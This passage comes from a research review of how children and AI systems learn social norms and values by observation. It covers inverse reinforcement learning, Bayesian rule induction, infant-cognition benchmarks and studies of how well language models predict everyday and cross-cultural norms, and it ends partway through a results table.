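The child who learned eight rules, all of which bound everyone, shows why. If each rule binds either everyone or only one group, nine rules can combine in 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 ways. Only two of these combinations fit the first eight rules, and they differ in whether the ninth rule binds everyone. If all 512 are equally likely, the child has learned nothing about the ninth rule from the first eight.

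Yet the same child reached a probability of 0.9 by treating every *share* of general rules as equally likely. This assumption favours worlds in which rules resemble one another, although it also sounds neutral. Every learner that generalises has some preference of this kind, even if nobody chose it. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) points out that scientists who prefer to test models on data they have held back must also be favouring some worlds over others.

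The no-free-lunch theorems don't show that each subject needs a learner designed for it, or that a machine needs a special bias to learn norms, because the world isn't a random draw from all possible patterns. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) says it is absurd, in real situations, to assume that structured data are no likelier than random data. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) argue in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that a single bias towards simple patterns could serve in every subject of interest.

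There is some evidence that neural networks have such a bias. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, showed that networks designed for images can also compress data from seemingly unrelated subjects. Compressing data requires finding regularities in it, so a bias meant for one subject can evidently be useful in others.

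A general preference for simplicity may be enough for a machine to predict which dessert the woman will take tomorrow, and if the prediction is wrong, the machine can correct it after seeing what she takes. But if the machine has concluded that she loves cake when she actually hates it, none of her choices will reveal the mistake, because both explanations predict the same choices. Simplicity can therefore solve the ordinary no-free-lunch problem without solving the one about values.

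### When the person is trying to teach

Ordinary IRL assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead treats the problem as a game between a human and a robot. Both aim to maximize the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The robot should help the human get what she wants without coming to want it itself. For example, if it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it should make her some.

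In their example, a woman values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. A robot initially considers every value of θ equally likely. It watches her make two items, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she acts only for herself, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5, with an expected value of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less. But the robot infers that she values both about equally and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her, or 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

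She should make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55), because this gives the higher total. Acting efficiently is therefore not always the best way to teach, even if the robot expects her to act efficiently.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot learning from demonstrations which parts of a grid were valuable. Across 500 randomly chosen rewards for each version of the task, the robot learned more accurately from a demonstrator who was trying to teach than from an efficient one. The efficient demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid, while the teaching demonstrator visited other good spots too. The robot also learned best when it expected the demonstrator to be fairly but not perfectly rational, because many different rewards can lead to the same perfect route.

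The demonstrators were programs that knew how the robot would interpret their actions. The theory also assumes that both sides start with the same prior over rewards and can coordinate their strategies. People may not know what a robot will conclude from their actions, and they may not be thinking about the robot at all. If the woman with θ = 0.49 didn't know the robot was watching, she would make two staples. A robot that assumed she was teaching it would wrongly conclude that θ was below 0.45.

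*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a case in which passive observation is not enough to infer what a person wants. Suppose one guest wants only cake, and another likes cake and fruit equally. Every sensible choice for the first guest is also sensible for the second, so no single choice can show the observer that a guest wants only cake. The paper proposes that people choose actions to convey what they want, and that the machine interpret those actions accordingly. A guest who wants only cake could then push the fruit away, which would serve no purpose if nobody were watching.

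This resembles a parent teaching a game, and it also requires the learner to assume that the demonstration is informative. Cooperation doesn't rule out a perfectly anti-rational teacher, like the cake-hater, who would choose the most misleading lesson available. A robot that trusted her would learn the opposite of what she wanted.

### People who forget, misjudge or are still learning

Most IRL programs treat people as choosing well apart from random mistakes, but real mistakes are more systematic. For example, Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that programs usually treat people as discounting the future at a steady rate, while psychologists have found that people give extra weight to the immediate present. Skalse and Abate think no realistic model will ever be completely free of such errors. Small errors can matter,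 and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes inferences about rewards as highly brittle when the model of behaviour is wrong.

Recent work tries to replace the assumption that people choose well with a more accurate one. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models some irrational behaviour as the result of imperfect memory. This would let a machine infer that a woman looking for her keys in the wrong place wants them and has forgotten where they are. The machine still has to assume that imperfect memory caused the mistake, and in this model it also has to know how the environment works.

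People may also not yet know what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider someone who tries various kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If all we know is that the person's choices come ever closer to the best on average, we can do nearly as well by always recommending whatever they chose last. But we can't learn how much worse the other films are, such as whether comedies are a close second or unbearable. A stronger assumption is that the person chooses each option with a probability that depends in a known way on their estimate of its reward, and that these estimates become accurate. Their choices then reveal the reward of every option, up to a constant added to all of them.

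In other cases, no amount of observation is enough. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) compares a user who misperceives rewards with one who perceives them correctly in a different environment. For example, one diner might underrate every meal at a good restaurant while another accurately judges the meals at a mediocre one. If both learn from experience in the same way, their records of choices and perceived rewards follow exactly the same probabilities, however long the records are. An observer would need independent information about the food to tell the diners apart.

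The same difficulty arises in predicting machines. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes an AI system that recommends one of two treatments. The system knows exactly how well each works for its current patients, and observers know what it is trying to achieve. Then it meets patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. Two different beliefs about how the treatments work would fit everything the system has done so far, but would lead it to recommend different treatments for these new patients. Bellot and colleagues derive a formula that shows when past behaviour is enough to rule out a decision. In this example, past behaviour rules out neither treatment.

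### What kind of assumption a learner needs

The theorems show that a learner needs some assumption linking behaviour to values. They don't show that the assumption must be innate or that an engineer must write it in, and it need not resemble anything in a human mind. A child who correctly concludes that the woman likes cake is relying on such an assumption, but the theorems can't show where the child got it.

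Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about what others want, and conclude that people must share assumptions they haven't learned from observation. This follows if people can observe only what others do. But children also have their own experience. A girl who likes cake knows that she reaches for it because she likes it. If she assumes that other people work much as she does, she can reject the idea that someone reaching for cake hates it and is acting against their own preferences. She doesn't need any innate belief about cake or norms to do this, but she does need to assume the similarity, which she can't prove by watching other people.

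Machines can get similar information from examples in which someone has stated the true reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* considers learning the link between rewards and behaviour from such examples. If a machine is told that a man hates being burned and observes him avoiding a hot stove, it can rule out the possibility that he always chooses what he likes least. He might still do so with desserts, so the machine must also assume that he chooses desserts in much the same way as he avoids stoves. That assumption is modest and isn't specific to norms.

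Pretraining might provide a similar link, because people often write about what they wanted, what they did and why it went wrong. A system that learned from this writing would still have to assume that people mostly mean what they write.

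## AI systems built to learn norms by observation

Engineers can write the assumption that links behaviour to values into a system by hand, or the system can learn it in training. Published results don't always make clear how much of it the engineers supplied, so the source of the assumption is worth checking for each system.

### A kitchen with a costly way to help

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) propose that an AI system could learn a community's values much as a child does, by watching people and inferring what they find rewarding. They tried this using inverse reinforcement learning in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen.

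Two chefs make onion soup, each in one half of the kitchen, and earn ten points per soup. The onions are close to the stove on the left but further away on the right. The left-hand chef can save the other a longer walk by leaving an onion on a bridge between the two halves, but this takes time away from making soup. The participants were 300 adults in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. In the first of three one-minute rounds, they played on the left. Participants didn't know that the other chef was a computer program, which signalled for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed.

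Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The researchers had predicted this difference because earlier work describes Latinos in the United States as more collectivist. But the amounts shared by the two groups overlapped a good deal, and the groups also differed in gender. Women made up 78% of the White participants and 52% of the Latino participants, and the researchers note that gender also influenced how people played.

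Recent experience also affected how much participants shared. In the second round they played on the right, and half of them had a partner who gave them onions. When they returned to the left in the third round, those who had received onions shared about twice as much as they had in the first round, while the others hardly changed. Since a minute of help can roughly double how much someone shares, a minute of their play is weak evidence of a lasting cultural value.

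To train their agents, Oliveira and colleagues cut the first round into 2,958 short stretches, each running from when a player picked up an onion to when the player put it down. About 16% ended at the bridge. The IRL program started with an arbitrary reward and computed how an agent would play to maximise it. It then compared the situations this agent encountered with those the players had encountered, adjusted the reward to shrink the difference, and repeated the process. One agent learned from the Latino players and another from the White players.

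The researchers then compared how much reward each agent attached to a sharing trip and to a cooking trip. The agent trained on Latino players attached relatively more reward to sharing. This held without further training in six new kitchen layouts, some of which made sharing easier and some harder. In a different task, the agents chose at each of 100 steps whether to keep their money or give one unit to a poorer neighbour. The agent trained on Latino players donated more often.

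The donation result is less surprising than it sounds. The researchers decided by hand that "the other chef has an onion" should become "the other agent has the resource", and they kept the rewards from the kitchen. Each agent got a reward of 1 for having the resource itself. When the other agent had it, the Latino-trained agent got 0.27 and the White-trained one got 0.08. An agent that gets over three times as much reward when its neighbour has money will tend to give more away. No people played the donation game or the new layouts, so nobody knows whether the agents' choices match what these groups would do there. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing it.

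The comparison with a child is also loose. The agents learned from adults, who had acquired their values long before, and the researchers had already sorted the examples by group. More importantly, the researchers chose the 18 numbers that described each moment of the game to the program, including whether the other chef had an onion and whether there was one on the bridge. A child in a strange kitchen would have to discover that these things matter and the colour of the chef's hat doesn't. Explaining how children discover what matters is a large part of what theories of children's learning try to do, but the program didn't have to discover it because the researchers had chosen the numbers.

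What the agents learned also describes only how much the members of each group tended to share. A player who gives away one onion for every four soups may think that everyone ought to share more, or may not see sharing as something people ought to do. House and colleagues separated these possibilities in their cross-cultural studies by asking adults which choice was more correct, and researchers could ask Overcooked players the same question. The IRL agents have no basis for objecting when another chef keeps every onion. Even if the work is read only as a study of preferences, its result depends on the description the researchers chose, because many different rewards could produce the same play.

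### Rules inferred from what others give up

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024), agents expect from the outset that the others may be following shared rules. Most Bayesian models of children's learning leave out this hypothesis.

The agents collect apples in a simulated world, where the apples grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirty. Each agent has its own territory and a role, such as farmer or cleaner. One possible norm forbids taking apples from another agent's territory. Another requires cleaners to clean the river once it is more than 30% polluted, and a third requires farmers to pay cleaners in apples.

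A newcomer joins three experienced agents that already follow five such norms, and watches them for 300 steps. Nobody tells it the rules or punishes anyone. It assumes that the others want apples, plan sensibly and all follow the same norms. When one of them walks past an apple on a neighbour's land, self-interest doesn't explain the choice, so the newcomer becomes more confident that a rule forbids taking the apple.

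The newcomer considers 68 possible norms, each with a prior of 0.05, and complies with a norm once its probability reaches 0.95. The evidence therefore has to multiply the odds by 361, from 19 to 1 against the norm to 19 to 1 in favour. If an agent were twice as likely to pass up an apple when the rule exists as when it doesn't, the newcomer would need to see this nine times. A three-year-old who objects to the puppet after one demonstration must start with a much higher prior, or treat a single deliberate action as much stronger evidence.

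The newcomer learned most of the five norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier agents that learned by trial and error needed millions. The comparison somewhat favors the new agents, since they started with a list that contained the correct norms and with a good model of how their world works.

They also learned many rules that didn't exist. After 75 steps, the newcomer had accepted only a quarter of the real norms, and 47% of the rules it had accepted were real. By the end, it had accepted 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of its accepted rules were real.

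Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan give two reasons why the newcomer learns false rules. Some candidate rules overlap, so evidence that cleaners must act when the river is 30% polluted also seems to support a rule that they must act at 40%. The newcomer also evaluates each rule separately to save computation, so it doesn't notice that one of them already explains what it saw. Many of these false rules are harmless, because anyone who obeys the real norm also obeys the similar false ones.

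The other reason is that the newcomer sometimes wrongly concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% polluted. It had never seen anybody move in those conditions, but only because the cleaners kept the river from getting that dirty.

This error has a different cause from the promiscuous normativity of three-year-olds, though the two look similar. Three-year-olds seem ready to assume a rule as soon as an adult does something on purpose, whereas the agent initially treats every rule as unlikely and goes wrong because there are events it never observes. Children in the experiment by Butler and colleagues also gave up a rule as more puppets departed from it, but no amount of further observation would correct the agent's false rule about a river that never gets dirty. A closer parallel is the experiment by Shtulman and Phillips, in which preschoolers judged physically unlikely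 events to be immoral.

The agents also missed a norm that a child might have caught. Farmers had to chase a cleaner to pay, and often failed. The newcomer's average confidence in the duty to pay reached only 0.4, because it tended to treat these failures as evidence against the duty. Meltzoff's 18-month-olds could work out what an adult was trying to do from failed attempts alone. A norm learner with the same ability could have counted the chase as evidence for the duty.

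In another experiment, three newcomers had no experienced agents to copy. They watched one another while trying out rules they thought might exist, and came to agree on a set of norms. Many of these were useless, such as a ban on moving while facing east. If one agent suspects a rule and obeys it, the others take its obedience as evidence and begin to obey as well, so a false guess can become a real norm. Some pointless human customs may have begun this way, and the same could happen among AI systems that learn norms mainly from each other.

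Norms could also disappear as old agents "died" and new ones replaced them. Duties attached to particular roles tended to disappear even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because a young cleaner had only one older cleaner to watch. But a ban on taking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps.

In this model, a norm is a rule that everyone obeys most of the time, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan programmed the agents to prefer obeying the rules they believe in. The agents therefore can't distinguish a norm from a disadvantageous habit that everybody shares. The researchers left out punishment and approval, but note that both would be further evidence of a norm. As in the kitchen, they also chose which kinds of rules the newcomer could consider. These were all about things like apples, dirt, territory and roles, so it could never learn a norm about, say, greeting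 a neighbour. They suggest that a language model could supply the candidate norms instead.

### Infants and machines watching the same videos

Researchers have also tested networks that begin with no theory of agents and have to learn one from examples. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnić and colleagues, 2021) turns classic infant experiments into silent animations of simple shapes moving around a grid. In its version of Woodward's experiment, a shape replaces the hand and goes to the same object eight times before the two objects swap places. The error in a network's prediction of what comes next takes the place of an infant's looking time.

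In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) showed the animations to 11-month-olds over video calls. The main experiment had 58 infants and six tasks, and the infants clearly succeeded at two. They looked longer when a shape went to a new object, and when a shape that had always moved efficiently took a needless detour. In the other four tasks, either they looked about equally long at both endings or the difference was too uncertain to interpret. The researchers suggest that some of these videos may have been confusing. In one, the shape had to fetch a key, and the infants had never handled such a key or seen what it does.

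Three neural networks trained on thousands of similar animations resembled the infants very little. One predicted that the shape would return to the same place, and the other two made no clear prediction about the object or the place. All three predicted efficient movement, more strongly than the infants did. But a hypothetical viewer that was never surprised would have come closer to the infants' overall pattern than any of the networks, partly because the infants showed no clear surprise in most of the tasks.

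A model with a built-in theory of mind does far better on the benchmark. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, built a Bayesian observer that assumes each agent has preferences among objects, has a characteristic level of efficiency, and will drop a goal it can't reach. The model learns the agent's preferences and efficiency from the eight opening scenes, much as the child who had learned eight rules knew what to expect of the ninth. The researchers gave the model the objects' positions, so it didn't have to find them in the video.

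Later networks narrowed the gap. Hein and Diepold, in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, found that a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, matched infants more closely than the earlier networks had. Li, Yasuda and colleagues (2024), in *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention*, trained another transformer only on the videos. The table compares its scores with those of the earlier networks and the Bayesian model. Each score is the share of video pairs in which the model rated the right ending as less surprising, so guessing would give 50%.

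| What the viewer should expect | 11-month-olds | Three early networks | Transformer of Li and colleagues | Bayesian model of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents seek a particular object, not a place | Yes | 26–48% | 74% | 99.7% |
| Different agents may want different objects | Unclear | 48–50% | 50% | 99% |
| Agents turn to another object if they can't reach their own | Unclear | 72–81% | 79% | 99.7% |
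| Efficient agents take the short way | Yes | 93–99% | 96% | 95% |
| Agents ignore a key when the barrier isn't in their way | Unclear | 55–78% | 57% | 97% |

These scores measure agreement with the predictions of psychological theory, which the infants did not always match. The Bayesian model scores almost perfectly on tasks where 11-month-olds showed no clear expectation, so its score is poor evidence that infants have the same theory. Li and colleagues also warn that such models do well on benchmarks whose designers made the same assumptions, and may do worse in real situations that those assumptions don't cover.

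A short program can make a model seem to contain less theory than it does. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) describes a model of an infant experiment in which a figure jumps over low walls for one object and higher walls for another. The researchers used one programming language with a built-in theory of physics and another with a built-in theory of minds, so they never wrote out Newton's laws or Bayes' rule. Both built-in theories are still part of the model's prior.

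Networks can also get the right answer for the wrong reason. In some of the videos, a key makes a green wall fade, and Li and colleagues' transformer seemed to predict the fading from how much time had passed. It scored 98% when there was no wall but 21% when a wall blocked the way and the agent had to travel further to get the key. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) raises a similar concern about tests of intuitive physics. A single surprise score for a whole scene can reflect something other than the event researchers care about, as can an infant's looking time.

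Li and colleagues added tasks that are closer to social life. In one, a shape approaches one of two others, and the correct prediction is that it will then imitate the one it approached. Köster and Hepach looked for a similar expectation in infants. The transformer was correct on this task only 39% of the time. It did slightly better than chance at predicting that a shape would approach a helper (61%) or avoid a hinderer (58%). When somebody moved an object while its seeker was away, the transformer almost always predicted that the seeker would go straight to the new location, as if the seeker knew about the move.

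These were small networks that learned only from simple animations, so their failures are weak evidence of what much larger systems can learn. Networks trained to predict the missing parts of ordinary video have since developed basic physical expectations, such as that hidden objects continue to exist, without anyone programming them in.

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text, with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The models, which included GPT 5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the same six tests as the children, one of which asked what characters in a story believed or felt. Larger models did better overall. On the story test, their mistakes were more like those of abler children, while the smallest models' mistakes were more like those of less able children. All of the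 models scored close to chance when rotating shapes mentally.

So networks can learn something about minds from large amounts of data, without a hand-written theory like that of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. But stories state much of what their characters see and do, and the models had been trained on a great many stories. Working out what a silent triangle wants is a different problem, closer to the one an infant faces.

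### Putting a prior into a network by training

The Bayesian models learn from few examples but only about what their designers thought to include, while neural networks can learn from almost any kind of data but usually need far more of it. McCoy and Griffiths (2025) combined the two in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. They used a Bayesian model's prior to generate many artificial languages, and had a network practise learning each one from a few examples. After each attempt, they adjusted the network's starting connections so that it would learn the next language better. The finished network could learn new artificial patterns from little data, as the Bayesian model could. It could also learn parts of English grammar from ordinary sentences, which such Bayesian models struggle with.

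This network got all of its bias from examples, as did the network that trained on made-up languages before real ones. But it already had that bias when it started learning English, as a newborn would have an inherited one, so someone who studied only how it learned English couldn't tell where the bias came from.

Researchers could try the same thing with norms by simulating thousands of small communities like the one with the apples and the river, each with different rules, and training a network to work out each community's rules from a few scenes. Some communities should have no rules, so that the network also learns when not to infer one. It might then recognise a norm in a new setting from very little evidence. But the designers would still have to decide how often a deliberate action follows a rule, whom rules usually bind and what people do when somebody breaks one. If they got these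 wrong, the network would learn the wrong prior. Training changes how the system gets its prior, but somebody still has to choose the examples, unless they come from records of how people actually live.

A more modest kind of prior is a sense of which actions are alike. Suppose a system learns that people disapprove of stealing a bicycle. If it groups actions as people do, it will also expect them to disapprove of stealing a car, but if it groups actions by the objects involved, it may conclude that riding a bicycle is wrong. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested how much this matters. Their agents chose among actions described in text and were rewarded according to people's ratings of the actions they chose. Agents generalised better and chose fewer harmful actions while learning when their judgements of similarity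 were closer to those of people. This held for ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness.

The researchers took some of these similarity judgements from language models, which had learned them from text and were not designed for moral learning. A general-purpose bias can therefore make learning values faster and safer. But the agents had an easier task than a child watching an adult with a suction head, because people rated every choice the agents made. The agents never had to infer from someone's behaviour whether there was anything to approve or disapprove of.

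## What large language models learn about norms from scale

The text that language models learn from is full of norms. People complain about queue-jumpers, apologise for arriving late and explain to their children why hitting is wrong. A model that learns to predict such text may also learn what people expect of one another. If so, pretraining would supply the prior, and the model could infer the values of a particular person or group from a few examples, without engineers having to design a bias for norms.

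### Pretraining as a prior

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it, without any change to its connections. Given three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model will usually translate the fourth. Researchers call this in-context learning.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) proposed that a model treats the prompt as evidence about what kind of text it is continuing. Its prediction is then an average over the possible tasks:

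P(next words | prompt) = Σ P(next words | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

By Bayes' rule, the probability of each task depends on how well it fits the prompt and on how common it was in pretraining. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that pretraining shapes the model to give roughly the answers this calculation would give, without carrying it out each time.

Suppose a prompt describes a party where half of the guests who kept their shoes on are children. The host tells off three of these guests, all adults. The rule might apply only to adults or to everyone. If the host picked the three at random from the guests who broke the rule, the evidence favours the adults-only rule by eight to one, by the same reasoning as with the four Glerks. A model trained on text where both kinds of rule were equally common would give the adults-only rule a probability of 8/9, or 0.89. A model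 trained on text where house rules for everyone were 99 times as common as rules for adults alone would give the general rule a probability of 99/107, or 0.93. The difference in training text would therefore lead the two models to opposite conclusions from the same prompt.

The mathematical results behind this account apply to settings simpler than real language models. The 2021 result concerns artificial text in which a hidden state determines what comes next, and later proofs concern simplified networks. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) also finds that uncertainty about the task in the prompt limits how well a model can do, however much pretraining it has had. More text can improve the prior, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity in a set of three examples.

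If the account is roughly right, models should do well on norms people often write about and worse on kinds of norms people seldom describe in writing. When examples are ambiguous, a model's conclusions should also reveal what pretraining led it to expect.

### Predicting what people find appropriate

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 questions about what is appropriate. One question concerned reading in church, for example, and another concerned crying on a bus. Each of 555 Americans rated 50 of the combinations from 0 to 9, which gave about 40 ratings per combination. The researchers then asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for each one.

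GPT-4.5 missed the average by 0.68 points on a typical question, and its estimates explained 89% of the variation in the averages. None of the 555 participants came as close. Participants had to answer in whole numbers, but even when GPT-4.5's estimates were rounded to match, it beat 553 of them. With the same rounding, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each beat at least 96% of participants.

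This comparison favours the models, because people gave their own opinions while the models estimated the average. Somebody who sees nothing wrong with crying on a bus, but knows that most people disagree, would score badly by answering honestly. A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), removed this difference by asking 320 people to estimate the average too. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme answers, as if each behaviour had to be simply right or wrong.

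A network can evidently learn a great deal about American norms from text, enough to predict what Americans will call appropriate without having a body, growing up or being scolded. It is less clear how much of this comes from pretraining. Strimling and colleagues credit statistical learning from language alone, but they tested finished chatbots, which companies usually also fine-tune on human feedback.

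The models make similar mistakes. Across all 555 questions, the errors of any two models correlated at between 0.29 and 0.60. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.73, while people rated it at 6.43, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated it too low. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people were thinking of hymn books and scripture. GPT-4.5 also rated mumbling at the cinema at 1.27, compared with people's 4.00, perhaps because "mumble" sounds negative, although mumbling is one of the more considerate ways to talk during a film.

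For the same reason, averaging several models' estimates barely improved them in the follow-up, while averaging people's estimates helped a great deal because different people make different mistakes. Combining people's and models' estimates worked best. A developer who checks one model's estimate of a norm against another's therefore learns much less than an independent check would show.

### Ninety societies that look too similar

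American norms are an easy case for language models, since so much text comes from Americans. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 everyday scenes. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating of each scene.

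The models greatly underestimated how much societies differ. The spread between societies in their estimates was 43% to 49% of the spread in the survey. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. The correlation between estimated and actual ratings across societies averaged 0.23 to 0.33, where 1 would be perfect. Eriksson and colleagues first noticed the small spread and a link with vulgarity in GPT-5's answers. They then preregistered both as predictions for the other three models, and the results confirmed both.

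Models did best on behaviours people call vulgar, such as kissing and flirting, and worst on ordinary ones, such as talking and reading a newspaper. This may be because people write openly about where couples may kiss in public but rarely about where one may read a newspaper. That would fit the suspicion that text leaves out norms everyone present can see, but with only 15 behaviours, the pattern may have other causes.

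Models may also have learned more than English questions elicit. Asking in local languages closed 22% to 69% of the gap in spread, depending on the model, but the extra variation matched the real differences better in only two of the four models. Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model recovered the difference between them in either language. When the question named no society, three of the models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States.

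The survey is an imperfect measure because about 70% of its respondents were students, but students and full samples gave nearly the same averages, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students hardly helped. *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass*, a press report by Dolan (2026), describes a separate study with a similar result for moral values. Models in that study overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of others.

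Models also mispredict how people respond to a broken norm. In *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), models predicted more punishment and intervention than people reported, and people preferred restraint. Perhaps this is because people write about the confrontations they had but not the ones they avoided. A model with this bias might predict well whether an act is wrong but overestimate how often anyone would object.

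### A debate with a secret rule

A model may have read about any real norm, so its success on real norms can't show whether it could learn a new one. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) therefore made up 48 arbitrary norms to test what they call normative competence, the ability to work out from interaction which norms a community enforces. One norm required a tick symbol in every message, another required the word "true" exactly twice, and another required opening with the invented word "gramblix".

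Three AI agents discussed difficult multiple-choice questions. Two of them ran GPT-5 nano and knew and followed the norm. The third, a newcomer, didn't know it and ran Gemma 3 4B, a small model with about four billion parameters. If the newcomer's message followed the norm, the others shared their answers and reasoning; otherwise, they replied "No response." This refusal was the only sanction, and it didn't indicate what the newcomer had done wrong.

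The experiment ran for 50 questions. At first the newcomer only watched the other two, then it took part more and more often. It had a good reason to learn, because it answered many more questions correctly once the others shared their reasoning.

In the simplest version, the newcomer's prompt included a record of its last ten debates. The newcomer rarely followed the norm, and its share of correct answers stayed below 30%. Replacing the small model with a version of Claude Sonnet didn't solve the problem.

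Wynn and colleagues conclude that remembering past debates isn't enough and that a newcomer needs a separate component for norms. But the newcomer's instructions in this version didn't mention norms and only told it to find constructive ways of restarting the conversation if others wouldn't engage. To succeed, it first had to infer that the silence was a punishment for breaking a rule. Three-year-olds are much quicker to suspect that a rule exists.

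### Adding a part that looks for norms

The researchers next added what they call a normative module, which uses a language model to edit the newcomer's message before sending it. They tried four designs:

- Direct Edit rewrites the message to resemble the other agents' messages.
- Infer + Edit writes a short description of the norm and then applies it.
- Contrastive compares accepted messages with rejected ones.
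- Theory of Mind keeps a record of what each agent seems to believe about the norm.

The modules helped a great deal, but unevenly. With Direct Edit, about 61% of messages complied. Infer + Edit reached 63% on Gemma 4 31B, which has 31 billion adjustable connections, but only 12% on GPT-5 nano and 6% on Qwen3 8B. Across the modules and models, compliance averaged 61% for norms that required a small insertion, such as a symbol, and 17% for norms that required using a word an exact number of times. Some differences had nothing to do with difficulty. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B complied 62% of the time when the norm was to open with "gramblix", but only 2% of the time when the norm was to open with "zorbax".

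Some of these failures may come from the instructions. The Contrastive module's editing prompt specified plain text with no special characters, although many of the norms required a symbol or an emoji. All four modules also got a hint that the memory-only newcomer lacked, either that a hidden norm existed or that the message should match the others. A fairer test of whether a separate component is necessary would add one sentence to the memory-only prompt, telling the newcomer that the others follow a hidden rule.

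### Copying the habits along with the rule

Real communities also contain habits that nobody enforces. To imitate this, Wynn and colleagues gave individual agents quirks that had no effect on whether the others shared their answers. The newcomers copied these quirks. The better a module followed the norm, the more quirks it tended to copy, and many modules copied quirks more often than they followed the norm.

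In one case the norm required a lightning symbol, but the Theory of Mind module's description also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". In another, the norm required a star, but the Contrastive module's description mentioned only "velmish". Both modules had information about rejected messages and copied somewhat less than Infer + Edit, but this didn't solve the problem.

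Copying everything is reasonable when it has no downside. A newcomer who doesn't know which of four habits will get them in can adopt all four and be sure of getting in. Direct Edit was also instructed to match the patterns in the transcripts, which partly explains its copying. A better test would give copying a downside. Keupp and colleagues found that preschoolers copy useless actions less under that condition.

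Wynn and colleagues capped messages at 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded quirks, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. Both the newcomer and its module were told about the cap. Accuracy and compliance fell steeply for nearly every combination of module and model. Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model used in the modules, lost more than half its performance on both measures with every module.

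The researchers interpret the drop in accuracy as evidence that models keep copying even when it hurts their performance. This is the most likely explanation, since the models that had copied most also lost the most accuracy. But long and elaborate transcripts could make the rule harder to find even for a model that copied nothing. Counting how many newcomers wrote sonnets, with and without the cap, would measure selectivity more directly than the drop in accuracy.

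### Is scale really not the problem?

Results from Wynn and colleagues suggest that scale matters, at least for finding and applying a single norm. Averaged over modules and norms, Gemma 4 31B followed the norm 69% of the time, against 36% for Qwen3 8B and 34% for GPT-5 nano. This isn't a clean test of scale, because the models come from different developers and differ in more than size. Still, the figures give reason to doubt the paper's claim that the gap in normative competence is not merely a result of insufficient prompting or scale. The evidence on copying favours that claim, because costly quirks badly hurt Gemma 4 31B's performance.

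Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later tested stronger models in *NormGym*, which placed a newcomer in a simulated café, bank or similar setting with several other characters and one of 50 hidden norms. Some norms closed off an area or a door, while others fixed the shape of a queue or reserved seats for characters in certain shirts. Anyone who broke the norm got a red cross, visible to everybody, for one step. The newcomer had 200 steps to learn the norm. They then tested it on tasks where the shortest route always broke the norm, and counted a success only if it finished the task without a violation.

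| Newcomer | Success in the familiar layout | Success in a new layout | Share of goals reached, ignoring the norm (familiar layout) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55% | 51% | 96% |
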